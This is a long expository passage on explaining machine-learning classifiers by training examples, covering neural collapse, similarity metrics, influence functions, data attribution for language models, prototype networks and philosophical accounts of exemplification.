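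Someone who asks why this is a cat may only want a reason to believe that it is. Nobody labelled the new photograph, so the model could have placed it among the dogs. If the model is usually right, its output is some evidence that the animal is a cat, just as knowing which things are pizzas can help us decide whether a new object is one. But the nearest example is not a second piece of evidence, because the software found it with the same embedding that produced the output.

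### Four shapes and two sets of labels

Suppose a model has to classify a red disc, a red square, a blue disc and a blue square. We represent each object by two numbers, the first for colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and the second for shape (1 for a disc, 0 for a square), so the red disc is (1, 1). Before training, the red disc is equally far from the red square and the blue disc. If we train the model on colour labels, it needs only the first number, and training may stretch differences in colour and shrink differences in shape. Training on shape labels may do the opposite. The table uses invented multipliers, 3 for stretching and 0.1 for shrinking.

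| Labels | Multiplier for colour | Multiplier for shape | Red disc to red square | Red disc to blue disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| colour | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| shape | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |

The software will therefore display the red square for one model and the blue disc for the other, and each example accurately reflects how its model works. Neither shows whether the red disc really belongs with red things or with discs. The multipliers work like the feature weights in Nosofsky's model, except that the labels determine their values.

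We could also label the red disc and the blue square "matched" and the other two "unmatched". A network with enough layers can learn these labels, and it may then place the red disc beside the blue square, even though they differ in both colour and shape.

Labels can also fail to settle the respect in which things count as similar. If every red thing in the training set is a disc and every blue thing is a square, a model can reproduce the labels from either colour or shape. Waterbirds, one of four datasets used in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem. It contains pictures of land birds, mostly against land, and water birds, mostly against water. If the software explains the output "water bird" by showing another duck on a pond, the viewer cannot tell whether the duck or the pond made the difference.

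### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, the labels may determine nearly everything about the embeddings. Papyan, Han and Donoho (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020) trained 480 models, with three types of network on seven sets of images. They kept training after the models classified almost every training image correctly, and observed four changes, which they called neural collapse.

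1. The embeddings of training images with the same label gathered at a single point, their average.
2. These averages moved towards equal distances from one another, in directions as different as possible. For C classes, measured from the centre of all the averages, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes that is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees.
3. The weights that the model uses to compute its output from the embedding lined up with the averages.
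4. The model's output became the label of the nearest average.

The last change produces Voronoi cells like those in Gärdenfors's theory, with the class averages as prototypes. But his theory allows orange to be closer to red than to green, whereas complete collapse makes all classes equally dissimilar, so the average cat is as far from the average dog as from the average truck. Training images with the same label have identical representations, and any two with different labels are the same distance apart. For classes, this is close to the ugly duckling theorem's result.

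If all the training cats are at one point, and the model outputs the label of the nearest point, then a nearest-example explanation always shows a training image with the label the model has just output, even when that label is wrong. If the model classifies a dog as a cat, the software displays a cat. The software also has no basis for choosing one cat over another, because they are all equally near.

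The explanation still has some content, because it correctly describes the last step of the calculation, in which the model compares the embedding with the class averages. But the viewer probably wanted to know why the photograph's embedding is close to those of cats, and showing her another photograph of a cat doesn't explain that. In a fully collapsed model, "most similar to a cat" means little more than "classified as a cat", so the explanation is nearly circular by definition, even as an account of the output.

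### How far the labels take over

Complete collapse is an ideal limit, and later researchers have found large departures from it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurs on training images but not on new ones. They also pointed out that a model trained for less than one full pass through its data will not collapse, and that developers often train this way on very large collections of text. In some of their experiments, more collapse made the embeddings less useful for other tasks. We would expect this if training on colour labels had removed most of the information about shape.

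The usual measure of collapse divides the variation of embeddings within classes by the distance between classes, so a ratio of zero means complete collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of about 0.0001 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. In 2025, Hill and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on four datasets and found that collapse did not seem to occur on any of them within the usual amount of training. They had expected collapse to explain why retraining only a model's last layer can improve its results for under-represented groups, but their evidence suggested that the improvement came from a better balance of groups in the retraining data.

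Training methods also affect whether collapse appears. According to *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), heavy use of altered training images often prevents a model from reaching the stage at which it does. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the algorithm used to adjust the model's numbers also has an effect. But *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have seen trends towards collapse in many kinds of network well before it is complete. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that when classes are sufficiently well separated, a certain way of training produces both approximate collapse and few errors on new cases. So a nearest example from a large, varied collection probably reflects more than the label, but how much more depends on the model.

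Even a model that seems to have collapsed can retain differences that its labels ignore. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a network on the five new labels. The embeddings formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that corresponded closely to the original classes. They used these smaller clusters to reconstruct ten labels and trained a simple classifier on them. It assigned 93 per cent of new images to the correct original class, nearly as many as a network trained on all ten labels usually does.

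They also tried the reverse, splitting each class at random to make 20 labels. In both experiments, the embeddings at some point formed ten clusters before moving towards the five or 20 that the labels required. Since the labels treated aeroplanes and dogs as one class, the separation between them must have come from the images and the design of the network. This similarity is weakly independent of "dog", although the researchers told their clustering program to look for exactly two groups in each pair. If they had not known about the original classes, they would have needed another reason to choose two.

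### Tests of relevance metrics

Before most of this work, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 relevance metrics in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They used two datasets each of images, text and tables of measurements, and put each metric through three tests.

The model randomization test compares a trained model with one whose internal numbers are random. If a metric ranks the training cases in nearly the same order for both, it doesn't reflect what the trained model does. The identical class test requires the nearest training case to have the label the model gave the new case. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly divided a dataset's original classes into two groups and trained a model to tell only the groups apart. The nearest training case had to come from the same original class as the new case. For example, if cats and frogs were in one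 group, a cat had to match another cat, not a frog.

The table shows results for six of the metrics. The scores are the average proportion of cases that passed.

| Metric | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of embeddings from all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
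| Dot product of last-layer embeddings | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function, which estimates the effect of removing a training case | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Dot products did badly because they favour long embeddings. In the earlier example, R had the highest dot product despite having the lowest cosine, and in these experiments a few extreme training cases were repeatedly returned for unrelated inputs. Hanawa and colleagues recommended the cosine of gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error on a case would change if we slightly changed each of the model's internal numbers. Two cases have similar gradients if adjusting the model to reduce its error on one would also reduce its error on the other.

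However, we need the label to calculate the error. In logistic regression, a simple model with one layer, the cosine of two gradients equals the cosine of the inputs multiplied by the cosine of the residuals, which are the model's probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose the model gives a new photograph an 80 per cent probability of being a cat and 20 per cent of being a dog. The metric uses the model's output, "cat", as the correct label, so the residual is (0.8 − 1, 0.2 − 0) = (−0.2, 0.2). A training cat with a 60 per cent probability of being a cat has the residual (−0.4, 0.4), and the cosine between the two residuals is 1. A training dog with a 30 per cent probability of being a cat has the residual (0.3, −0.3), and the cosine is −1. With two classes, the cosine of the residuals is always 1 for the same label and −1 for different labels. If all the pixel values are positive, the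 cosine of the inputs is positive too, so every training cat will score above every training dog, regardless of how the animals look.

A near-perfect result on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because both the metric and the test use the labels. Hanawa and colleagues wanted the test to exclude explanations that users would find absurd, such as showing a dog to explain the output "cat", because people tend to stop trusting software that seems to make mistakes. But if the model has placed a cat among the dogs, showing a dog may be the accurate explanation, and could help the user notice that something is wrong. The test measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is true.

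The randomization test doesn't use labels as its standard, but it is easy to pass. A program that used the model's internal numbers to shuffle the training cases would pass it. The identical subclass test adds more, because it uses labels the model never received. Residuals alone did no better than chance on it, so the rest of the gradient must contain information about the inputs that the training labels did not supply. As in the experiment with the merged classes, this similarity is weakly independent of "cat", but the researchers still needed people's original labels to decide which matches were correct.

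### Training without labels

Many programmers now train models without human labels such as "cat". In one common method, the programmer makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it, mirroring it or changing its colours. She then trains the model to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give different photographs different ones.

But she does have to decide which alterations leave an image "the same", and that choice can have the same effect as labelling the images. Training will tend to bring the red disc and the blue disc together if she changes the colours of the four shapes, and the red disc and the red square together if she keeps the colours and distorts the outlines. Hahn and colleagues had to make a similar choice about which transformations of dots and Lego bricks to count as simple.

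Whether this makes an explanation circular depends on her reasons. She may mirror photographs because a camera can photograph an animal from either side, and vary the colours because light changes during the day. She can know both facts without knowing what a cat is, so the resulting similarity is weakly independent of that category. Such a reason is harder to find for letters. A mirrored "b" is a "d", so to choose safe alterations she must already know which marks count as the same letter. And if she tries many sets of alterations and keeps the one that best reproduces people's labels, the resulting similarity depends on those labels, so she can't cite the model's clusters as independent evidence that the labels are right.

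Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text supplies the correct answers. Each possible next word is, in a sense, a class. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reported that, across hundreds of language models, signs of neural collapse increased with model size and amount of training. Such collapse would make the beginnings "she knocked on the" and "he forgot to lock the" similar for the model, because people tend to continue both with words like "door".

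Training text also contains people's categories, even when no annotators have labeled it. A model may represent "penguin" and "robin" as similar partly because many authors have called both of them birds. That similarity can help explain what the model outputs about penguins, but using it to explain why penguins are birds would rely on those authors' classification.

### What the cosine measures

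Search engines and other software often use the cosine to compare embeddings of texts or products. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that for some models the result is arbitrary. The paper studied simple recommendation models, which represent each user and each item by a list of numbers and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two lists.

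Suppose a user is represented by (2, 1) and two films by (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 for the first film and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. If we multiply the first number for both films by 3 and divide the user's first number by 3, the predictions don't change. We can rescale the second number in the same way.

| User | First film | Second film | Predictions | Cosine between the films |
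|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The three versions of the model make identical predictions, but by cosine the two films are unrelated in one version, very similar in another and nearly opposite in the third. The cosine therefore cannot explain why the model recommends either film. Goodman said that importance depends on context and interest, but here it depends on a choice of scale that does not affect what the model does.

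Training sometimes fixes the scale. Programmers usually add a penalty for large numbers, to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Steck and colleagues showed that the cosines are arbitrary if the penalty applies only to the products of the two sets of numbers, but unique if it applies to each set separately. They left open whether the unique cosines measure similarity in meaning well. They proved these results only for linear models, though they expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems. They suggested training the model on the cosine itself, or making the comparison in terms of the original data.

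They also tested the models on simulated data, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. The cosines varied greatly with the scale and the penalty. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of similarity in meaning. They first had to create their own categories to judge whether a cosine was correct.

Studies of real text have found other distortions. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reported that, with the language model BERT, the cosine understated how similar people found frequent words. Embeddings may also favour some directions over others (anisotropy). For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. If every embedding contains that number, it doesn't help distinguish texts, and without it the two embeddings point in opposite directions. *Anisotropy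 Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether the cosine is reliable for a given model. Such a check can prevent mistakes, but showing that it works requires a standard of which texts are alike that doesn't come from the cosine.

A cosine can be more informative if we break it into a sum with one term for each axis of the embedding. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotated and rescaled embeddings to make more of the axes interpretable. A score of 0.6 might then consist of 0.5 from an axis on which animals score highly and 0.1 from all the others. This addresses the viewer's uncertainty about whether red or round mattered, since it shows how much each respect contributes. But somebody has to look at the words that score highly on an axis and recognise them as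 animals, so the labels still depend on categories that people already have.

### Explaining by analogy

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposed that software sometimes display an analogy instead of a similar case. He used data on 172 mathematics journals, each with a grade from A* down to C and scores on five criteria, such as citations per year and number of articles. Suppose a journal's manager wants to know why it received a B and not an A. The software could show her a similar journal with a B, but she may reply that hers is slightly better and that the difference is enough for an A. To address that difference directly, the software could use an analogy. It could show her an A journal and a B journal that are alike except that the A journal publishes 100 more articles a year, and then another A journal that differs from hers in the same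 way.

Hüllermeier measures an analogy of the form "a is to b as c is to d" by comparing the difference between a and b with the difference between c and d on each criterion. If the scores run from 0 to 1, and a exceeds b by 0.30 while c exceeds d by 0.25, the degree of analogy is 1 − |0.30 − 0.25| = 0.95. If one difference is positive and the other negative, the degree is zero. The average over all the criteria gives the overall degree for the journals. Unlike Gentner's theory, this method requires no description of causes or other relations.

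The red disc is to the red square as the blue disc is to the blue square, since the two figures in each pair share a colour and differ in shape in the same way. Suppose we know the labels of the first three and want to predict the label of the blue square. If the labels are for colour, the two red figures have the same label, so the blue square should have the same label as the blue disc. If the labels are for shape, the two red figures have different labels, so the blue square should have a different label from the blue disc. Both predictions are correct. A nearest-example method had to weight colour or shape more heavily to get these answers, but the analogy gives them with equal weights.

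The analogy fails for the labels "matched" and "unmatched". The red disc is matched and the red square is not, so the analogy suggests that the blue disc should be matched and the blue square should not, but in fact the blue square is matched and the blue disc is not. People who describe shapes by colour and by whether they are matched would not accept the analogy, because in their terms the two pairs differ in opposite ways. The method removes the need to weight the respects in this example, but not the need to choose them. Hüllermeier recognises that success depends on how we describe the cases, and suggests selecting the most relevant features beforehand.

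The journals' features are at least weakly independent of their grades, since anyone can count citations and articles without knowing which journals have an A. The selection of analogies might still be circular. For any one journal, there are 171 × 170 × 169 ways to choose the other three in order, or nearly five million. Among so many, the software could probably find a fairly strong analogy for a B and another for an A. If it displays only those that agree with the grade being explained, it has used that grade to choose the evidence. A fairer procedure is to collect the strongest analogies before checking which grade they support, and then report how many support each grade. Hüllermeier describes a prediction method that counts votes this way, but leaves open how to choose the best analogy or set of analogies for an explanation. He also describes his evidence as anecdotal and calls for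 a study with users.

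## Testing a model's examples without relying on its labels

Suppose an image classifier labels a new photograph "cat", and the software explains this by displaying a training photograph of a tabby. The tabby photograph is also labeled "cat" and its embedding is close to the new photograph's, but training used the labels to shape the embeddings, so neither fact shows that the tabby photograph affected the output. To test whether it did, we could remove it from the training data and train the model again. If the model still outputs "cat" with the same confidence, the tabby photograph made no difference, however similar the two animals look. We could also alter the new photograph and see whether the software still displays the tabby, or ask people what the two photographs have in common.

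### Deleting an example and training again

Training a model again for each of a million examples would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result with a tool that statisticians had developed for much smaller models. We imagine giving one training example slightly more weight and calculate how the trained model would shift. The influence of a training example z on a test case t is

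I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L is the gradient of that error. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the average error on the training data rises as we move the model's internal numbers away from their fitted values. Where it rises steeply, the other examples constrain these numbers, so a single example can't change them much. Deleting z is the same as reducing its weight by 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the estimated change in the error on t is −I(z, t)/n. If this is positive, the model would do worse on t without z, so z was helpful.

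We can test the estimate on a model with a single internal number, a guess at what a penguin weighs. For three penguins of 1, 2 and 6 kilograms, the guess with the smallest squared error is their average, 3 kilograms. Deleting the heaviest penguin lowers the average to 1.5 kilograms, but the estimate predicts a fall to only 2. The estimate is poor because one penguin is a third of the data. With a thousand penguins, its error would be only a tenth of a per cent of the true change.

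Koh and Liang compared such estimates with real retraining. For a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neural network test was slightly easier because they continued training the existing network without the example instead of retraining it from scratch.

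They also found that an example can be similar without being helpful. One of their models distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H out of the formula, every training 7 counted as helpful for recognising a new 7 and every training 1 counted as harmful, much as the cosine of gradients always favours examples with the same label in a simple two-class model. With H restored, many of the 7s were harmful. Some were so unlike the new 7 in the model's terms that training on them made the model less confident of the right answer.

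A training example can help a model classify an image without resembling that image. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. In the simpler model, the most influential photographs had pixels similar to those of the image being classified, and photographs of fish mostly helped it recognise a fish, while those of dogs mostly hindered it. In the neural network, some of the most helpful photographs for recognising a particular fish were of dogs that looked nothing like it, even by the network's own measure of similarity.

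A claim that an example influenced an output is true if the output would have been different without that example. We can check this by retraining the model, without first deciding whether a dog is like a fish. The labels still help cause the output, but we don't use them to test whether the explanation is right. Influence is therefore a weakly independent criterion of relevance. However, the explanation no longer works by similarity. A viewer who learns that a photograph of a dog helped the model to recognise a fish has learned something true about its training, but she probably won't see why the photograph helped.

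A second calculation can sometimes show in what respect the examples matter. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom did return, and the model then made many mistakes about other children. For one such mistake, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. Koh and Liang then estimated the effect of changing each feature of those four children's records, and found that the entry recording that the patient was a child contributed a great deal. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed that entry's importance, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights.

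### Retraining large models

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average error and that any change to the model's parameters would raise it. Large neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to the grammar that language models learn, therefore interprets influence as how a trained model would respond if a sentence had slightly more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing a language model's training data.

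Chance also makes the comparison harder. Training a network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. If we delete the tabby and the output changes, this randomness may be the cause. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) kept everything random the same in both runs and asked how one particular model would have turned out on other data. Their method works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight.

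To test it, they repeatedly removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its actual errors with the predicted ones. For Gemma-2B, a language model of about two billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier it was 0.96, against 0.25 for the older methods. The predictions became less accurate when more of the data was removed, up to 20 per cent, because the method assumes that the effects of small changes add together. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports similar scores for this method in a test that retrained GPT-2, an older language model, 400 times.

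These results are impressive, but a random 1 per cent of a large dataset includes many examples, whereas an explanation picks out a few. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test closer to what a viewer needs. The researchers put false facts into the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each person or thing concerned and retrained the model. The retrained model gave the false answers less often than when they chose the examples by simpler methods that don't estimate influence.

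The exact method also takes three to five times as much computation to explain one output as it took to train the model, and it requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports correlations of 0.99 or more over three short stretches of the training of models with 152 million parameters. Over a full training run, though, the quantity that the method carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step, enough to multiply it by 54 to 147 over a thousand steps and make the result unstable. According to *dattri-LLM* (2026), the method could not run with the training software of OLMo-3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, although methods that need only the finished model could. The best evidence therefore comes from short periods of training, while a large model learns most of what it knows over a very long one.

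### When many examples teach the same thing

Deleting one example at a time can miss the influence of examples that repeat the same information, even if the effect of each deletion is estimated perfectly. Suppose fifty documents all state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If we delete any one of them, the model still learns the fact from the other 49. By this test, none of the fifty explains the model's answer, although the model would not have learned the fact if all fifty were deleted. The same problem arises when several marksmen shoot a prisoner at once and any one of the bullets would have killed him.

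The obvious remedy is to delete all fifty documents together, but then somebody has to decide which documents belong in the group. The natural way is to collect those that state the same fact, which again means sorting things by what they have in common. We have to do this sorting ourselves, but it needn't be circular, since we can recognise statements about Warsaw without knowing how the model uses them.

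Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the difficulty by writing the documents themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Since the model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, the researchers knew which documents it had learned each answer from. They then checked how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per function, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of them, but with fifty it found fewer than 10 per cent. EK-FAC, another method, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones, which shows that superficial likeness can distort the rankings even of a method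 designed to measure causes. An ordinary search for matching words did well, but only because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual measure of error. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient of that error contains the factor 1 − p. A model that has learned a fact thoroughly may give the crucial word a probability of 0.99, so the factor shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth, while less relevant words keep most of theirs. The researchers removed the factor and scored each document by its highest-scoring words only. The share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate set of facts, removing the factor also improved the results of retraining tests, in one case almost fivefold. But finding the documents that teach a fact can conflict with predicting the effect of deleting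 them. If fifty documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them changes little, so a method that predicted this correctly would score all fifty near zero and appear to have failed to find them.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed whole groups of training examples and actually retrained the models. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one experiment, they removed all the sentences they could find with words like "himself" and trained a second model on what remained. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, such as whether "the boy hurt himself" is more probable than "the boy hurt herself". The removed sentences must have made a difference to these questions, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

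The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. For words like "himself" the highest figure was 30 per cent, and for facts about the world it was 35 per cent. When a model trained on Wikipedia answered a question about the capital of France, for instance, its most influential sentences were more likely to mention only Paris or only France than both. Among the top sentences for facts, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two names and 19 per cent mentioned both.

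The method may still have been right in some of the remaining cases. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the word "himself", but it may well help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The researchers used a grammarian's category to decide which sentences counted as relevant, and sentences outside it can still affect the output. To find out whether such sentences did, they would have to delete them too and retrain the model. They also trained each model only once, so some results may be due to chance.

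### Altering the photograph

Influence functions explain a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built comparison with examples into the model itself, a prototype network that identifies birds.

1. It divides a photograph into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers.
2. It compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and records the best match for each prototype.
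3. It adds up the match scores, with weights, to get a total for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total.

The score for a match is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the patch and the prototype and ε is a tiny number. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores about 0.7. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The program can therefore show a patch of the new photograph beside the matching training patch, such as two red breasts, and report how much the match added to the total for "robin". The match is a step in the calculation, unlike a nearest example chosen afterwards.

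As in other classifiers, the labels influence which patches the model places close together, so two patches may match because both come from robins, whether or not they look alike. We can test this by changing the photograph in a way that people can't see and checking whether the patches still match.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested prototype matches in two ways. By adding noise too faint for a person to notice, they made a prototype of a bird's head match the belly of a bird in a photograph. They also trained a network on photographs that they had compressed for only some species. The compression left traces that people can hardly see but that strongly affected the match scores. A viewer comparing two red breasts would naturally think that colour or shape had produced the match, when the network may have relied on compression.

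The first experiment is open to the objection that nobody adds such noise to real photographs, so it shows only that a determined attacker can fool the network. This objection applies less to the second experiment, because photographs from different sources often differ in compression, lighting or camera, and training does not discourage a network from using a difference that helps it to reproduce the labels. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested including compressed and otherwise altered photographs in the training data. This can train a network to ignore the alterations that its programmers have thought of, though it may still rely on others.

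In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) kept the network and improved its explanations. They altered the hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape of a photograph, one at a time, and measured how far each match score fell. If changing the hue sharply lowers the score for two red breasts but changing the shape barely does, the software can add that the match depends on colour. The explanation then includes the respect in which the two are similar, as Goodman demanded, and anyone can check it by altering another photograph. The method is limited to the five respects the researchers chose, but they could vary these without knowing any bird's species.

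Two years later, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues changed the training instead. Their PIP-Net makes two altered copies of each photograph and learns to assign corresponding patches in both to the same prototype. This groups patches that look alike to people, provided people regard the alterations as unimportant.

### What viewers learn from the examples

A match that depends on something visible may still not help the person who sees it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that we should judge whether people understand such a system by how successfully they can use it. On that view, people's feeling that they understand it counts for little, and an explanation should help them tell when the model is wrong.

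*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of visual explanation, including two that use prototypes, in a study with nearly a thousand participants. In one task, participants saw a photograph, the model's output and one explanation, and judged whether the output was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. Participants accepted roughly seven in ten of the correct outputs, but also more than half of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible outputs and had to choose the right one, which they found difficult. They also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings often differed from the network's scores.

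The participants evidently got some information from the explanations, since they accepted correct outputs more often than wrong ones. But the explanations also made wrong outputs look convincing. We should expect this if an explanation always shows the best match for whatever the model outputs. Any photograph of a bird probably has some patch that resembles a patch in a photograph of any given species, just as any two things share some property.

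### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers have also compared what people find similar with what a model represents as similar, without reference to any particular output. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected nearly 1.5 million answers about 1,854 objects. To get a model's answer, a researcher computes embeddings of the three pictures, finds the two whose embeddings are most similar and takes the remaining picture as the odd one out. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People agree with each other on only about two-thirds of these choices, so we can't expect much more than that from a model.

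*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared many image models with these answers, and most models fell well short of that limit. Larger models did not agree with people noticeably more than smaller ones. Training data and training task made more difference.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to bring models' similarity judgements closer to people's. They adjusted one model to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate choices for a much larger collection of photographs, and trained other models to agree with those choices. They then tested these models on new answers from 473 people. Some sets of three pictures came from three different categories, some from a single category, and some contained two pictures from one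 category and one from another. After this training, the models matched people's choices more closely. They were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at classifying unusual photographs, which suggests that they had learned something useful about the world from the human judgements, and not only how people answer odd-one-out questions.

Whether human judgements are an independent check depends on what we want to check. Suppose the three pictures show a penguin, a robin and a seal. Many adults will choose the seal because they know that the other two are birds. If a model also chooses the seal, that agreement gives us no separate reason to think that penguins and robins belong together. Both answers may come from the same zoological classification, which the adults learned at school and the model learned from its labels. This worry applies especially to the third kind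 of test in the 2025 study. The researchers took two pictures from one existing category and one from another, so anyone who knew the categories could answer without considering how the pictures looked.

An experimenter can reduce the problem by using unfamiliar things, such as the drawings of Gexes and Zofs. She could also ask viewers what a model's two patches have in common without revealing the model's output. But the problem doesn't matter to a designer of explanations who wants to know whether viewers will see the likeness that an explanation relies on. Their actual judgements are the right standard for that, even if they depend on categories learned from zoology.

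However, agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation is true. A model might reproduce every odd-one-out choice people make and still rely on a watermark when it classifies photographs. Training a model to agree with people may make its examples easier to interpret, but it also changes the model, and we still have to alter the new model's data or inputs to learn what it relies on.

### The tailor's swatch

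If viewers misread examples, perhaps the examples should show more clearly what they are examples of. Goodman, a critic of similarity, explained how a sample can do this. He said that a thing exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. A tailor's swatch has countless properties, but it is a sample of only some of them, such as its colour and weave, and not of others, such as its size and shape. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he tells of a customer who orders material exactly like the sample and receives hundreds of tiny pieces with zigzag edges. She and the shop agreed about which properties the swatch had, but the shop misunderstood which of them it exemplified.

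The father's robin is like the swatch, because his daughter has to work out which of its properties he means. The tabby that the software displays to explain the output "cat" leaves the user with the same task. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, argues that most explanations of image classifiers go wrong at this point. She builds on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who developed Goodman's idea into a theory of how examples help us understand things. People who can tell which property an example exemplifies can also judge new cases, because they know which other things share it.

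Mann distinguishes two kinds of example by how easily a viewer can misread them. A sample is like a snapshot of an unusual robin among several other birds. An exemplar, a term she uses more narrowly than usual, is like a field guide's drawing of a typical robin, which emphasises the red breast and leaves out the clutter. She counts training photographs chosen as typical or influential as samples. A viewer who sees several robins will probably assume that the birds matter, although the model may be responding to the background or a watermark. Maps that highlight the important part of a photograph are somewhat better, but they mark a region rather than a property, so a viewer who sees the breast highlighted still doesn't know whether its colour, texture or roundness made the difference.

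Mann prefers pictures that a program generates by adjusting an image until the model responds to it as strongly as possible. These pictures should contain mostly features that the model associates with the class. But without restrictions, the program tends to produce surreal images with parts of several birds at odd angles, which people find hard to relate to real birds. If programmers require more natural images, the program brings back features that merely tend to accompany the important ones. For example, a natural-looking robin needs something to perch on, such as a branch, and the viewer can't tell whether the branch matters to the model.

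Mann also considers an objection close to the charge of circularity. An ornithologist can draw a good robin only because she already knows which features distinguish robins. Someone designing an example to show which features a model relies on would likewise need to know those features already, so the example seems to presuppose the understanding it should produce. Mann answers that examples have two uses. In teaching, someone who already understands uses the example to help another person, so there is no circle. In research, an example can be the source of new understanding if a reliable procedure produces it. She cites researchers who learned new things about a network by generating images for each of its 10,000 units.

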